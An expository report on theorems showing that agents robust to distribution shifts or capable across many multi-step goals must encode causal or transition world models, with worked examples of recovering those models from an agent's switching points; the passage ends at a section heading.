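# Theorems that robust or general agents must learn causal world models

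## Background: agents, interventions and the question of world models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a program that plays chess, a robot that cleans a building or a doctor who decides whom to treat. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations, and any goal or situation it is told about, to an action. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved two theorems about what can be inferred about an agent's environment from its policy. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent continues to do well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices under those changes determine a model of what causes what in the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve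 many multi-step goals, its choices determine approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. This report calls the first result the "shift theorem" and the second the "goal theorem".

Both theorems bear on an old question: can an agent be robust or general without learning how its environment works? They show that agents meeting their conditions cannot. A thermostat can keep a room warm with no knowledge of heat, but habits and correlations alone are not enough for these agents. They must have learned a world model, which here means a description of the environment from which one can predict the results of actions or interventions. Others use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, found it applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and remarked that one can view even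 a policy as containing a model implicitly. The two theorems make that last idea precise enough to prove.

### Agents with and without models

The question arises in practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose a robot has to learn its way across a building. A model-based robot estimates where each action leads from each place and what reward follows, then uses those estimates to plan a route. A model-free robot learns without these estimates of where actions lead. In Q-learning, the standard example, it keeps one score for each pair of place and action, an estimate of all the reward to come, and adjusts the score after every move. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives one practical reason to prefer a model, which is that a physical robot may have seconds to spare between actions,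 and Q-learning leaves most of that time idle because it makes only one update per action. A model also helps when the building changes. If someone locks a door, the model-based robot can correct one entry and plan again, while the model-free robot has to relearn every score that depended on the door.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case against internal models in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), which describes mobile robots that ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them from activities running in parallel, each connected directly to sensing and acting, with no central model of the office. In his view, the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again has little need for a stored description, which may be out of date. In a reply in the same volume of the journal, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David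 Kirsh granted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do, though neither he nor Brooks had a proof of where that limit lay.

Thirty years of engineering seemed to favour Brooks. Richens and colleagues concede that researchers trained model-free agents to handle a wide range of tasks, while accurate models of real systems remained hard to learn. They also concede that an agent that plans with a model can do no better than the model allows. But there was evidence that networks trained without an explicit model had learned one. Richens and Everitt point to a 2022 experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered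 board, even for positions outside the training data.

A parallel dispute concerned whether agents need causal knowledge. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, had argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Work on "transportability" seemed to support him. It had established what causal knowledge a learner needs to carry conclusions from one setting to another, but only for learners whose assumptions are all constraints on causal structure. Neural networks have many other built-in biases, and these might be enough. Richens and Everitt therefore called it proof by assumption to conclude from transportability theory that agents need causal models. They wanted a result that assumed nothing about how the agent works inside.

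### Interventions, shifts and regret

In the shift theorem, a causal model is a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph of causes and effects, without loops, together with a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. It predicts both what one will observe and the results of interventions, which are outside changes to how a variable gets its value.

Two variables are enough to see the difference. Let Y record whether a patient has a certain infection and X whether the patient has a fever. Infection causes fever, so the graph is Y → X. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the infection and 160 of these run a fever; of the 800 without it, 80 run a fever for other reasons. A doctor who observes a fever should put the chance of infection at 160/240, or two thirds. Now consider a ward where every patient has had an injection that causes fever. Here someone has set X from outside, which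 the notation writes as do(X = 1), and a fever no longer carries any news about infection. The chance is back to 200/1,000:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.67, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.20.

The second figure follows from a general rule. A Bayesian network represents the joint probability as a product with one factor per variable, here P(y)·P(x | y). To predict the result of setting X, we remove its factor, P(x | y), keep the rest, and give X its new value.

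The records of the first 1,000 patients do not determine the direction of the arrow. A network with the arrow reversed, X → Y, reproduces them perfectly if 24% of patients have a fever, two thirds of those have the infection, and about 5% of the others do. This network is medically absurd but summarises the records just as well. It gives a different answer for the ward with the injections, because if fever caused infection, two thirds of those patients would have the infection.

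An agent's score can depend on which network is right. Suppose it scores one point for each patient whose infection status it guesses correctly. Among the original patients, its best policy is to guess "infected" exactly when there is a fever, which is right 88% of the time. Moving to the new ward is a domain shift, a change in the environment's probability distribution. An agent that keeps its old policy there guesses that everyone is infected and is right 20% of the time, whereas guessing "not infected" for everyone would be right 80% of the time. Regret, written δ, is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the arrow were reversed, the old policy would also be the best one in the new ward, and its regret would be zero.

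Richens and Everitt model domain shifts as interventions, which covers many cases, including moved objects in an image, noise added to an input, and a treatment given to a whole ward. They acknowledge that some shifts do not fit naturally, such as a change in which variables the environment contains, or a biased selection of cases. Their theorem requires only that the agent can handle the shifts that are interventions, so it still applies if the agent also meets other kinds.

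The goal theorem models an environment that changes step by step as a controlled Markov process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, each giving the chance p that taking action a in state s leads next to state s′. That chance depends only on the current state and action. For example, if pushing a shut door opens it with probability 0.7, the chance that it is still shut after two pushes is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The one-step probabilities can be used to predict what happens under any policy over any number of steps, so they count as a world model.

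A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning, without the reward. Richens and colleagues leave the reward out because their agent receives its goal as an input, and any number of goals can be set in the same environment. They measure performance by a failure rate relative to the best achievable chance of reaching the goal.

### The good regulator theorem

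Long before 2024, there was a famous theorem associated with the idea that good control requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, are usually cited for the claim in their title, but they proved something much weaker. Their regulator sees the state S of a system and picks an action R, and the two together fix an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, as small as possible. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. It could reduce the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already likelier overall, so it isn't optimal. In each state, then, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without doing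 worse. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a deterministic function of the state, R = h(S), and "model" in the theorem means only this function. The function may even be constant. If one setting of a valve produces the same outcome in every state, a valve fixed at that setting counts as a model. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks, with good reason, that it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model of anything.

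*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) raised a further problem with the proof, which gives the regulator the state of the system and so leaves it nothing to infer. In the repaired version, information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to carry something in memory from the first to the second. Suppose a weather report arrives in the morning, and at noon someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tonight, at a price not known before. If the price is 0.35, the regulator should refuse the ticket after a report that puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and buy it after one that puts the chance at 0.4, so its memory must distinguish the two reports. If any price is possible, the memory must distinguish every pair of different chances, and if it must also hold as little information as possible, it will record nothing else about the report. Wentworth proved the general result.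 When the second stage can select among enough different games, and the regulator plays all of them optimally with the smallest possible memory, that memory is equivalent to the probability distribution of the system's state given the first stage's information, which is much closer to a "model" than a stuck valve is.

He had replaced entropy with expected utility, and was unsure whether a regulator with imperfect information could be handled using entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives a proof for that case.

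A different repair of the theorem covers every successful regulator. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and senses. Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop, which succeeds at holding a door open, although the belief that the observer ascribes to it never changes. Any theorem under which all successful regulators have models must allow trivial models like this one, and ruling them out means requiring more of the regulator than success.

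The agents in the DeepMind papers must do well across many shifts or many goals, unlike a doorstop, which does one job in one kind of situation. These shifts and goals play much the same part as Wentworth's many games. Both papers discuss Conant and Ashby's theorem and present their own as a less ambiguous successor. Richens and colleagues say they do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

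### Computing the model from the policy

The two papers share a form of argument. Each describes a recovery procedure, an algorithm that computes a world model from the agent's policy alone, and proves a bound on the model's error for any sufficiently competent agent. Because the procedure does not observe the environment, any information it returns about the environment must already have been in the policy.

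If someone buys a rain ticket whenever its price is below the chance of rain and refuses whenever it is above, we can work out that chance from his choices, even if he never mentions it. We offer him a ticket at 0.5, then at 0.75 if he buys or 0.25 if he refuses, and keep halving the range. Ten answers narrow the chance to an interval of width 1/1,024. If he had only ever faced one price, his policy would have contained a single yes or no, and we could have learned only whether the chance was above or below that price. This is why both theorems require competence over a wide range of tasks.

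Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. If the agent is optimal, one can use its policy to answer any question about correlations or interventions that one could answer with the true model. If the agent has some regret, its policy yields an approximate model. Richens and colleagues compare recovering a model in this way with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning computes a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning computes the goal from a policy and a model, and this approach computes the model from the policy and the goal.

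This argument does not depend on how the agent was trained or what it is made of, so it applies equally to model-free agents. For the same reason, it does not show what happens inside an agent. The ticket buyer might be reading his answers off a sheet of a thousand prices without considering the weather, and we could still infer the chance of rain from the sheet. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

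## Agents that adapt to changes: how their choices reveal cause and effect

We learned the ticket buyer's estimate of the chance of rain by adjusting the price until he changed his mind. In the proof of the shift theorem, we similarly change the environment by degrees until the agent switches to another decision. The point where it switches gives us a probability, and with enough different changes we obtain all the probabilities and arrows in the causal model.

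### The task and the agent

Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant, an AI system that diagnoses diseases from symptoms. It learned from records of people who took painkillers when they felt ill, but a new user takes them every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. Taking painkillers is therefore not a sign of illness for this user, though the drugs dull symptoms just as much as before. To give good advice, the assistant has to treat the prescription as an intervention on one variable and work out the consequences for the others.

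A causal influence diagram describes tasks like this. It is a causal Bayesian network with two extra variables, a decision D (here the diagnosis) and a utility U (here 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if not). The other variables, here demographics, disease, painkiller use and symptoms, make up the environment. Arrows into D come from the variables the agent observes, and arrows into U come from the variables the utility depends on. Each environment variable has a probability table and U has a formula, but D has neither because the agent's policy determines it. If the agent observes nothing, its policy is a single decision.

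We want to recover the model. We know the payoff formula and have a list of the environment variables, but we do not know the arrows or the probabilities. The agent may observe only a few of these variables, or none.

We access the agent through a policy oracle, which takes a shift σ and returns the policy that the agent would follow in the environment altered by σ. An optimal oracle always returns a best possible policy. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its policies, so it covers both an agent that works them out in advance and one that experiments in each new environment.

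Richens and Everitt are mostly interested in agents that work out in advance how to decide well after a change. Suppose a doctor sorts patients by risk, using their signs and medical history, and the hospital moves him to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases in some patients and causes side effects in others. He knows about the treatment, but he cannot relearn how to sort patients by making random decisions and watching what happens to them. If he decides well in this ward and would do so in every other ward of this kind, he must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. The same goes for any medical AI that replaces him. If a doctor did experiment in each ward, his eventual decisions would also reveal the causal model, but he might have learned part of it on the ward.

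The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. A blog post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents find out about changes through their senses, which are part of the world, whereas the policy oracle in effect senses them from outside it. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one. If an agent does well without being told the shift, the theorem applies to it too, because we can supply the information and let the agent ignore it. This is correct, but it doesn't help with an agent whose observations don't reveal the shift, since that agent can adapt only if someone tells it what has changed.

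### What the theorem assumes

The task must be unmediated, which means that the decision does not change any environment variable that the payoff depends on. For example, a diagnosis does not change the disease. The probability of each state is therefore the same whichever decision the agent considers, and decisions differ only in their payoff in each state, which we can calculate from the payoff formula. Classifying images and predicting prices meet this condition, but steering a robot does not, because each movement changes where the robot is. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version of the theorem that covers such tasks.

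Richens and Everitt also assume domain dependence, which excludes tasks in which one policy is best whatever the distribution of the environment. If "take two aspirin" were the best advice in every possible state, an agent could always give it without knowing anything about the environment. Domain dependence guarantees that for any decision the agent makes, another decision is better in some state of the environment, so we can always find a way to make the agent switch.

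The list of variables has to be causally sufficient, meaning that it includes every common cause of the variables on it. Suppose X and Y are both effects of some Z that we left out. Forcing X to change would not affect Y, and forcing Y to change would not affect X, but the two would still be correlated. No network over X and Y alone can represent both facts. Richens and Everitt note that a sufficient list always exists if every correlation has a causal explanation, a principle they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The agent doesn't have to observe the variables on the list.

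The most demanding assumption is that the agent is optimal under every shift that is a mixture of local interventions on the listed variables, including hidden ones. A local intervention remaps a variable's values without using any other variable, for example by fixing the value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture chooses among local interventions at random, which covers shifts such as random noise. The assumption is restricted to local interventions because we can describe them before we know which variables cause which. "Give the drug to everyone with a fever" is not local, because it makes the drug depend on fever. If the drug turned out to cause fever, this shift would create a causal loop, and the agent's task would no longer be well defined.

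The set of shifts is still huge, because we can give a variable any distribution by fixing it at different values with different probabilities. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* counts this against the theorem, since the more shifts an agent has to handle, the less it resembles any real one. Richens and Everitt also call the set's size a limitation. They expect an agent that can handle fewer shifts to reveal a less complete model, but their theorem doesn't establish how much it would reveal.

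We must also be able to mask, or hide, some or all of the agent's observations. The proof makes the agent switch decisions by forcing the environment into a state where another decision has higher utility. If the agent could see a variable that affects utility, the forced state might contradict what it sees. Richens and Everitt count masking as a local intervention, but the blog post is right to dispute this. Hiding the thermometer from the doctor is different from giving every patient the same temperature, which would also change whatever temperature causes. Masking is an additional assumption, though a mild one if we control what the agent receives as input.

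The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The numbers that define a task are the probabilities in the tables and the payoffs in each state, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every exception satisfies some exact polynomial equation in these numbers, and the solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the space of possible values. A task whose numbers are drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being an exception.

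Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with a chain X → Y → U, in which X determines only how widely Y varies around zero and the payoff is D + Y. Changing X changes the variance of the payoff but not its average, so it never affects the best decision. Unfortunately, the example breaks domain dependence as well, since the largest possible D is best whatever happens to Y. We can repair it with a third variable:

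- Z is 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 if D matches Z.
- The agent also receives Y, whatever it decides.
- Y is 1 or −1 with equal chances if X = 0, and 3 or −3 with equal chances if X = 1.

Now the best decision depends on the distribution of Z, so domain dependence holds. But Y adds the same amount to the payoff under both decisions, so no shift in X or Y makes the agent switch decisions. The agent can therefore be optimal under every shift without having learned anything about X or Y.

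Exceptions like this have zero volume because the amount added must be exactly equal for both decisions, but they need not be rare in practice. Many things affect how well off someone is without affecting what he should do. For example, sunshine improves a student's day whichever answer he ticks in an exam. It is therefore sensible to read the theorem as applying only to variables that can affect the agent's choice.

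### The switching point

Given these assumptions, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint probability distribution of all the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly (Theorem 1 of the paper). These include variables that affect the payoff only because the agent observes them and acts on them.

The proof begins with any shift σ we want to learn about. Assume for now that we have masked all the agent's observations. Given σ, the oracle returns some decision d₁. Domain dependence guarantees that in some state of the environment another decision, d₂, has higher utility than d₁, and we can find that state from the utility function. Let σ′ be the shift that sets every variable to its value in that state, so that the agent chooses d₂ under σ′.

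Next we mix the two shifts in a lottery that applies σ with probability q and σ′ with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not which shift the lottery selects. It chooses d₂ when q = 0 and d₁ when q = 1, so it must switch somewhere in between. The expected payoff of each decision is linear in q, because it is a weighted average of the payoffs under σ and σ′. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if there are only two decisions, there is exactly one switching point.

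With more than two decisions, others may be best for intermediate values of q. The agent then follows the upper edge of a bundle of lines, as *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* pictures it, and it never returns to a decision it has abandoned. We use the point q\* where it first abandons d₂ for some other decision d₃, which may or may not be d₁. At that point both have the same expected payoff:

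q\*·Q + (1 − q\*)·Δ = 0, and therefore Q = Δ·(1 − 1/q\*).

Here Δ is the utility of d₂ minus the utility of d₃ in the state that σ′ produces. We know Δ from the formula. The unknown, Q, is the average of the same difference under σ, and we can now calculate it.

Here σ′ plays the same role as the price in the ticket example. The agent can value each decision under σ′ without knowing anything about cause and effect, because the shift has fixed everything. Under σ, some variables still respond to their causes, so the agent has to know how they respond. The mixture makes the agent compare a quantity we know with one we want to find out.

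To find q\*, Richens and Everitt draw many values of q at random and count how often the agent chooses d₂. The agent chooses d₂ whenever q is below q\*, so the fraction of d₂ choices approaches q\* as the number of draws grows. (The simplified proof in their appendix mistakenly puts d₁ below q\*, instead of above it as in the full proof.) Repeatedly halving the range, as with the ticket prices, would find q\* with fewer questions. An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late, so the recovered model is approximate.

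### A worked example

Suppose the environment has two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1. The agent observes neither. It earns 1 if its decision D matches Y and 0 otherwise. Unknown to us, the probability that Y = 0 is 0.7 when X is forced to 0 and 0.2 when X is forced to 1.

We start with the shift do(X = 0). The agent chooses D = 0, as it should, since that is right 70% of the time. The other decision would be best if Y were certain to be 1, so we mix in the shift do(X = 0, Y = 1). With weight q on do(X = 0), the expected payoffs are

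D = 0: 0.7q

D = 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

They are equal when 1.4q = 1, so the agent switches at q = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714. We see only the switch, but we know the rules of the game. If p is the unknown chance that Y = 0, the same calculation gives a switch at q = 1/(2p), so p ≈ 1/(2 × 0.714) ≈ 0.7.

Under do(X = 1), the agent chooses D = 1, so this time we mix in a shift that forces Y to be 0. With weight q on do(X = 1), the expected payoff of D = 1 is 0.8q, and that of D = 0 is 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q. The agent switches where these are equal, at q = 1/1.6 = 0.625. From this switching point, we calculate that the chance of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

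The chance of Y = 0 is 0.7 when we force X to be 0 and 0.2 when we force it to be 1, so X causes Y. We learned this from the points at which the agent changes its guess, without observing X or Y.

We still need to find how often X is 0 when nobody interferes. Suppose the true chance is 0.4. Then the chance of Y = 0 without interference is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the agent guesses D = 1. When we mix the unaltered environment with do(Y = 0), the agent switches its guess at q = 1/1.2 = 0.833, and from this we can calculate that the chance of Y = 0 without interference is 0.4. We already know that Y = 0 has a chance of 0.7 when X = 0 and 0.2 when X = 1, so the chance of X = 0 must be (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4.

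| Shift we want to learn about | Agent's decision | Shift we mix in | Switching point | What we calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | D = 0 | do(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.714 | P(Y = 0 given do(X = 0)) = 0.7 |
| do(X = 1) | D = 1 | do(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.625 | P(Y = 0 given do(X = 1)) = 0.2 |
| none | D = 1 | do(Y = 0) | 0.833 | P(Y = 0) = 0.4, hence P(X = 0) = 0.4 |

The agent's choices show that the arrow runs from X to Y. Data on X and Y alone could not show this, just as the fever records could not show the direction in that example. If the arrow ran from Y to X, forcing X would not affect Y, so the chance of Y = 0 would be 0.4 in both cases and the agent would switch at 0.833 both times.

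### Working back from the payoff

The example was easy because Y had only two values, so each switching point left us with one unknown. In general, a switching point gives a single number Q, which may depend on many unknown probabilities. The rest of the proof consists of choosing shifts so that Q depends on only one unknown probability.

We begin with a variable that directly affects the payoff, mask all the agent's observations, and fix every other variable. The first variable's distribution then depends only on the values we set for its direct causes, so any probability we recover is an entry in its conditional probability table. To find its direct causes, and so the arrows into it in the causal graph, we change the fixed variables one at a time and see which changes alter its distribution.

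If the variable has more than two values, there are still too many unknowns. Suppose a shop can stock an item for a week or leave it out. Stocking it pays the number of sales minus 1, and the number of sales is 0, 1 or 2. If the chances of these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, stocking the item is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. It is also worth 0.1 if the chances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so a shopkeeper would switch between stocking the item and leaving it out at the same point in either case. To tell the two cases apart, we use a local intervention that merges two of the values by cancelling the sale whenever there would have been exactly one. Now there are either no sales or two. Stocking the item is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 with the first set of chances and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 with the second, so the switching points differ and we can calculate the chance of two sales. Merging a different pair of values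 gives us the chance of exactly one.

Then we go back a step, to the causes of the variables whose tables we have just recovered. We did this when we calculated the chance of X = 0 from that of Y = 0. For a variable with two values, or one in which we have merged all but one of the values, the general formula is

p = (Q − β₀)/(β₁ − β₀),

where p is the probability we want, of one particular value. β₁ is the average advantage of one decision over the other when the variable takes that value, and β₀ is the average advantage when it doesn't. We can calculate both from the payoff formula and the tables we already have. In the example, the average advantage of D = 0 over D = 1 was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when X = 0 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when X = 1, and the third switching point gave Q = −0.2. So the chance of X = 0 is (−0.2 + 0.6)/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, as before. The formula fails if β₁ and β₀ are equal,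 but that takes an exact coincidence of the kind that "almost all" excludes. In this way we can follow each chain of causes back from the payoff until there are no more causes to find.

Some variables affect the payoff only because the agent sees them. Fever was such a variable in the earlier example, where a doctor scores a point for guessing correctly whether a patient has an infection. The score depends only on the guess and on whether the patient is infected. If we masked the fever, we could learn nothing about it from the doctor's guesses, so to study a variable like this, we let the agent see it and mask the rest.

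In that example, 80% of infected patients had a fever. To recover this figure, we mix a shift that infects everyone, with weight q, and a shift that leaves everyone healthy but feverish, with weight 1 − q. A fraction 0.8q of patients are then infected and feverish, and a fraction 1 − q are healthy and feverish. When the doctor sees a fever, his best guess is "infected" if 0.8q is larger than 1 − q. He switches at q = 1/1.8 = 0.556, and (1 − q)/q gives 0.8. For uninfected patients, we mix a shift that makes everyone healthy, with weight q, and one that makes everyone infected and feverish. The doctor switches at q = 1/1.1 = 0.909, which gives 0.1, the rate of fever among the uninfected. Since the two rates differ, infection causes fever.

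The procedure ends when we have covered every variable that affects the payoff or the agent's observations. We learn nothing about variables that affect neither. If the infection also causes a rash that no one looks at and that doesn't affect the score, the doctor can be optimal under every shift without knowing the rash exists.

### From a causal model to good policies

Theorem 3 of the paper states the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can find optimal policies. For a given shift, they can alter the model to match, calculate the expected payoff of each decision under each possible observation, and choose the decision with the highest expected payoff for each observation. In the worked example, suppose someone arranges for X to be 0 in 90% of cases. Under the model, the chance of Y = 0 is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, so the agent should now choose D = 0. If the model is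 slightly wrong, the policies may be slightly worse than optimal, and for small errors the regret grows in proportion to the error.

This direction was already well known for exact models. It is interesting because it covers more than Theorem 1 needs. Theorem 1 starts from an agent that is optimal for one payoff under local interventions, while Theorem 3 gives optimal policies for any payoff that depends on the model's variables, including under shifts that make one variable depend on another, such as making Y copy X. For example, if the payoff changed so that guessing Y = 0 correctly earned 3 points and guessing Y = 1 correctly still earned 1, the agent should choose D = 0 in the unaltered environment, because its expected score would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 for D = 1.

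Together, the two theorems let us recover the causal model from the policies of an agent that has only ever been good at one task, then use that model to find the best policies for other tasks. The method of Theorem 1 leaves out variables that had no effect on the original payoff, so Richens and Everitt slightly overstate the case when they say a model recovered this way can be used for any other decision task in the same environment. For example, the doctor's policies would not help us with a task that rewarded predicting rashes.

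### Why one decision reveals so much

Theorem 1 shows that optimal policies encode all the causal relations among the variables that affect the payoff, including relations between two variables that the agent never observes. This is surprising because an agent can choose well by knowing only which decision has the highest expected payoff, which depends on how a single variable, the payoff, responds to the shift.

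Richens and Everitt describe a case where inferring causes from an agent's choices could be useful. Patients may have either or both of two diseases that no one can observe directly. A doctor decides whether to give a painkiller, which is very effective against the symptoms of one disease, moderately effective against those of the other, and of little use to patients with neither. He prescribes it only if he expects enough benefit to justify its cost. Each disease also has a treatment that switches it off. By using these treatments and watching how the doctor's prescribing changes, we can work out how often the diseases occur together and whether one causes the other. Most methods for discovering causes measure the responses of many variables to an intervention, but this one measures only the doctor's prescriptions.

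It's also surprising that adapting to new conditions and discovering causes turn out to be the same problem. An engineer who wants a classifier to keep working in a new hospital may not be thinking about causation. But if he succeeds for every shift the theorem covers, the causal model can be calculated from his classifier's outputs, and he can't succeed if his data leave that model undetermined.

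Each answer from the agent is a single choice, but many answers together can reveal a causal model because we can ask about as many shifts as we like and adjust their weights as finely as we like. With ten binary variables, there are 512 ways to fix the other nine for each variable, so there are up to 5,120 switching points to find. Locating each one to within about a thousandth takes ten answers, for a total of up to 51,200, and the theorem assumes that the agent gets every one of them right.

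## Agents that pursue many goals: how their choices reveal transition probabilities

To prove the goal theorem, we again look for the point where the agent switches, but this time we keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. We make the agent bet on whether an action will have a certain result more than a given number of times, then raise that number and note when the agent switches its bet.

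### Goals, agents and environments

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. They state such goals exactly in linear temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to write instructions and safety rules for robots. The simplest goals combine a set of acceptable situations with a time, which can be now, next or eventually. A situation is a state of the environment together with the agent's action in that state. Examples of these goals are "press the reset button now", "have the machine running at the next step" and "be in the engineer's office eventually".

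We can string sub-goals together into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. To report the fault, the robot must eventually reach the engineer and then, at the next step, tell him about it. We can also join sequences with "or". The robot's overall goal is to fix the machine or report the fault, so it succeeds if it completes either sequence. Suppose a cleaning robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in any order and then return to its charger. Its goal is two sequences joined by "or", one for each order. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the cleaning robot's goal has depth 3.

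The proof depends on a rule that the agent must move on to the next sub-goal in a sequence as soon as it first achieves the current one. Suppose the goal is to press the reset button eventually and find the machine running at the next step. If the first press doesn't work, the robot has failed. Without the rule, it could keep pressing until the machine started, and would almost certainly succeed even if the button worked only one time in a thousand. We could then learn nothing from its choices about how reliable the button is.

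The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history of everything that has happened so far and returns an action. It needs the history because the right action can depend on which sub-goals it has already achieved. For example, a robot that has to press a button ten times must keep count. The policy is deterministic, so it always returns the same action for the same goal and history.

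The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal. If fixing the machine works 50% of the time and finding the engineer works 80% of the time, the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. A robot that always tries to fix the machine has a failure rate of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal of depth N or less. Because the rate is relative, an agent can meet this condition and still fail to achieve most of its goals. If the best policy achieves a goal only 1% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to achieve it at least 0.5% of the time.

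The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees the current state. The process must also be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. For example, if the robot can repair the machine, the machine must be able to break again. A building with an open lift shaft that the robot could fall into and never leave would violate this assumption, and many real environments contain similar traps.

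Later papers show that some of these conditions are stronger than necessary. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allow policies that choose at random. Cifuentes's paper also extends the theorem to environments whose state the agent can't fully see, as does *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav).

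### What the theorem guarantees

Let p be the probability that taking action a in state s leads next to state s′. Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that we can compute an estimate p̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This holds for every transition in the environment, so together the estimates form a complete world model. For an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 on goals up to depth 201, the estimate of a transition with p = 0.3 is off by at most √(0.42/(200 × 0.9)) = 0.048. Increasing the maximum depth about a hundredfold, to 20,001, at the same failure rate lowers this bound tenfold, to 0.0048.

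When δ is small and N is large, the error is much smaller than this, at O(δ/√N) + O(1/N). The first term disappears for an optimal agent (δ = 0), so increasing the depth N a hundredfold reduces that agent's error about a hundredfold.

### Turning a transition into a bet

An agent's choice between two courses of action normally shows only which is more likely to work. Cifuentes gives the simple example of a track of five squares numbered −2 to 2. The agent starts at 0 and can try to move left, which works with probability p_L, or right, which works with probability p_R. If an attempt fails, the agent stays where it is. Moving outwards from either end takes it back to 0. The goal is to reach one of the ends and be back at 0 at the next step.

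An agent that always goes left is sure to reach the left end eventually, and then has one try at jumping back to 0, so it achieves the goal with probability p_L. An agent that always goes right achieves it with probability p_R. If an optimal agent goes left, then p_L is at least as large as p_R. But the agent would go left whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

To find the value of a probability, we need to offer the agent two options that both depend on that probability, one of which gets better as it rises while the other gets worse. Suppose we want to know how often the reset button works. State s is the robot standing at the faulty machine, action a is pressing the button, and state s′ is the robot standing at a running machine. We choose a number of attempts n and a threshold k, and give the robot this goal:

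- turn left now, then press the button on the faulty machine n times, with at most k successes; or
- turn right now, then press the button on the faulty machine n times, with more than k successes.

We can call these the low bet and the high bet. The robot turns left or right to place its bet, but any two different actions would work. In the paper, the robot places the low bet by taking the action we are testing and the high bet by taking some other action.

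The first action is essential because it commits the robot to either at most k successes or more than k. One of these outcomes must occur, so without the commitment the robot would always achieve the goal. Nayebi describes the goal as a one-shot commitment and builds his own theorems on bets of the same kind.

Each attempt takes two sub-goals. First, the robot must eventually be at the faulty machine and press the button. Then, at the next step, the machine must be running (state s′) for a success, or the robot must be in any state other than s′ for a failure. The first action adds one more sub-goal, so n attempts take N = 2n + 1 sub-goals, and ten attempts require depth 21. Because the successes can come at different times, "at most 3 successes in 10 attempts" covers 176 sequences: 1 with no successes, 10 with one, 45 with two and 120 with three. The low bet joins these sequences with "or",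 and the high bet does the same with the other 848.

### The chance of winning each bet

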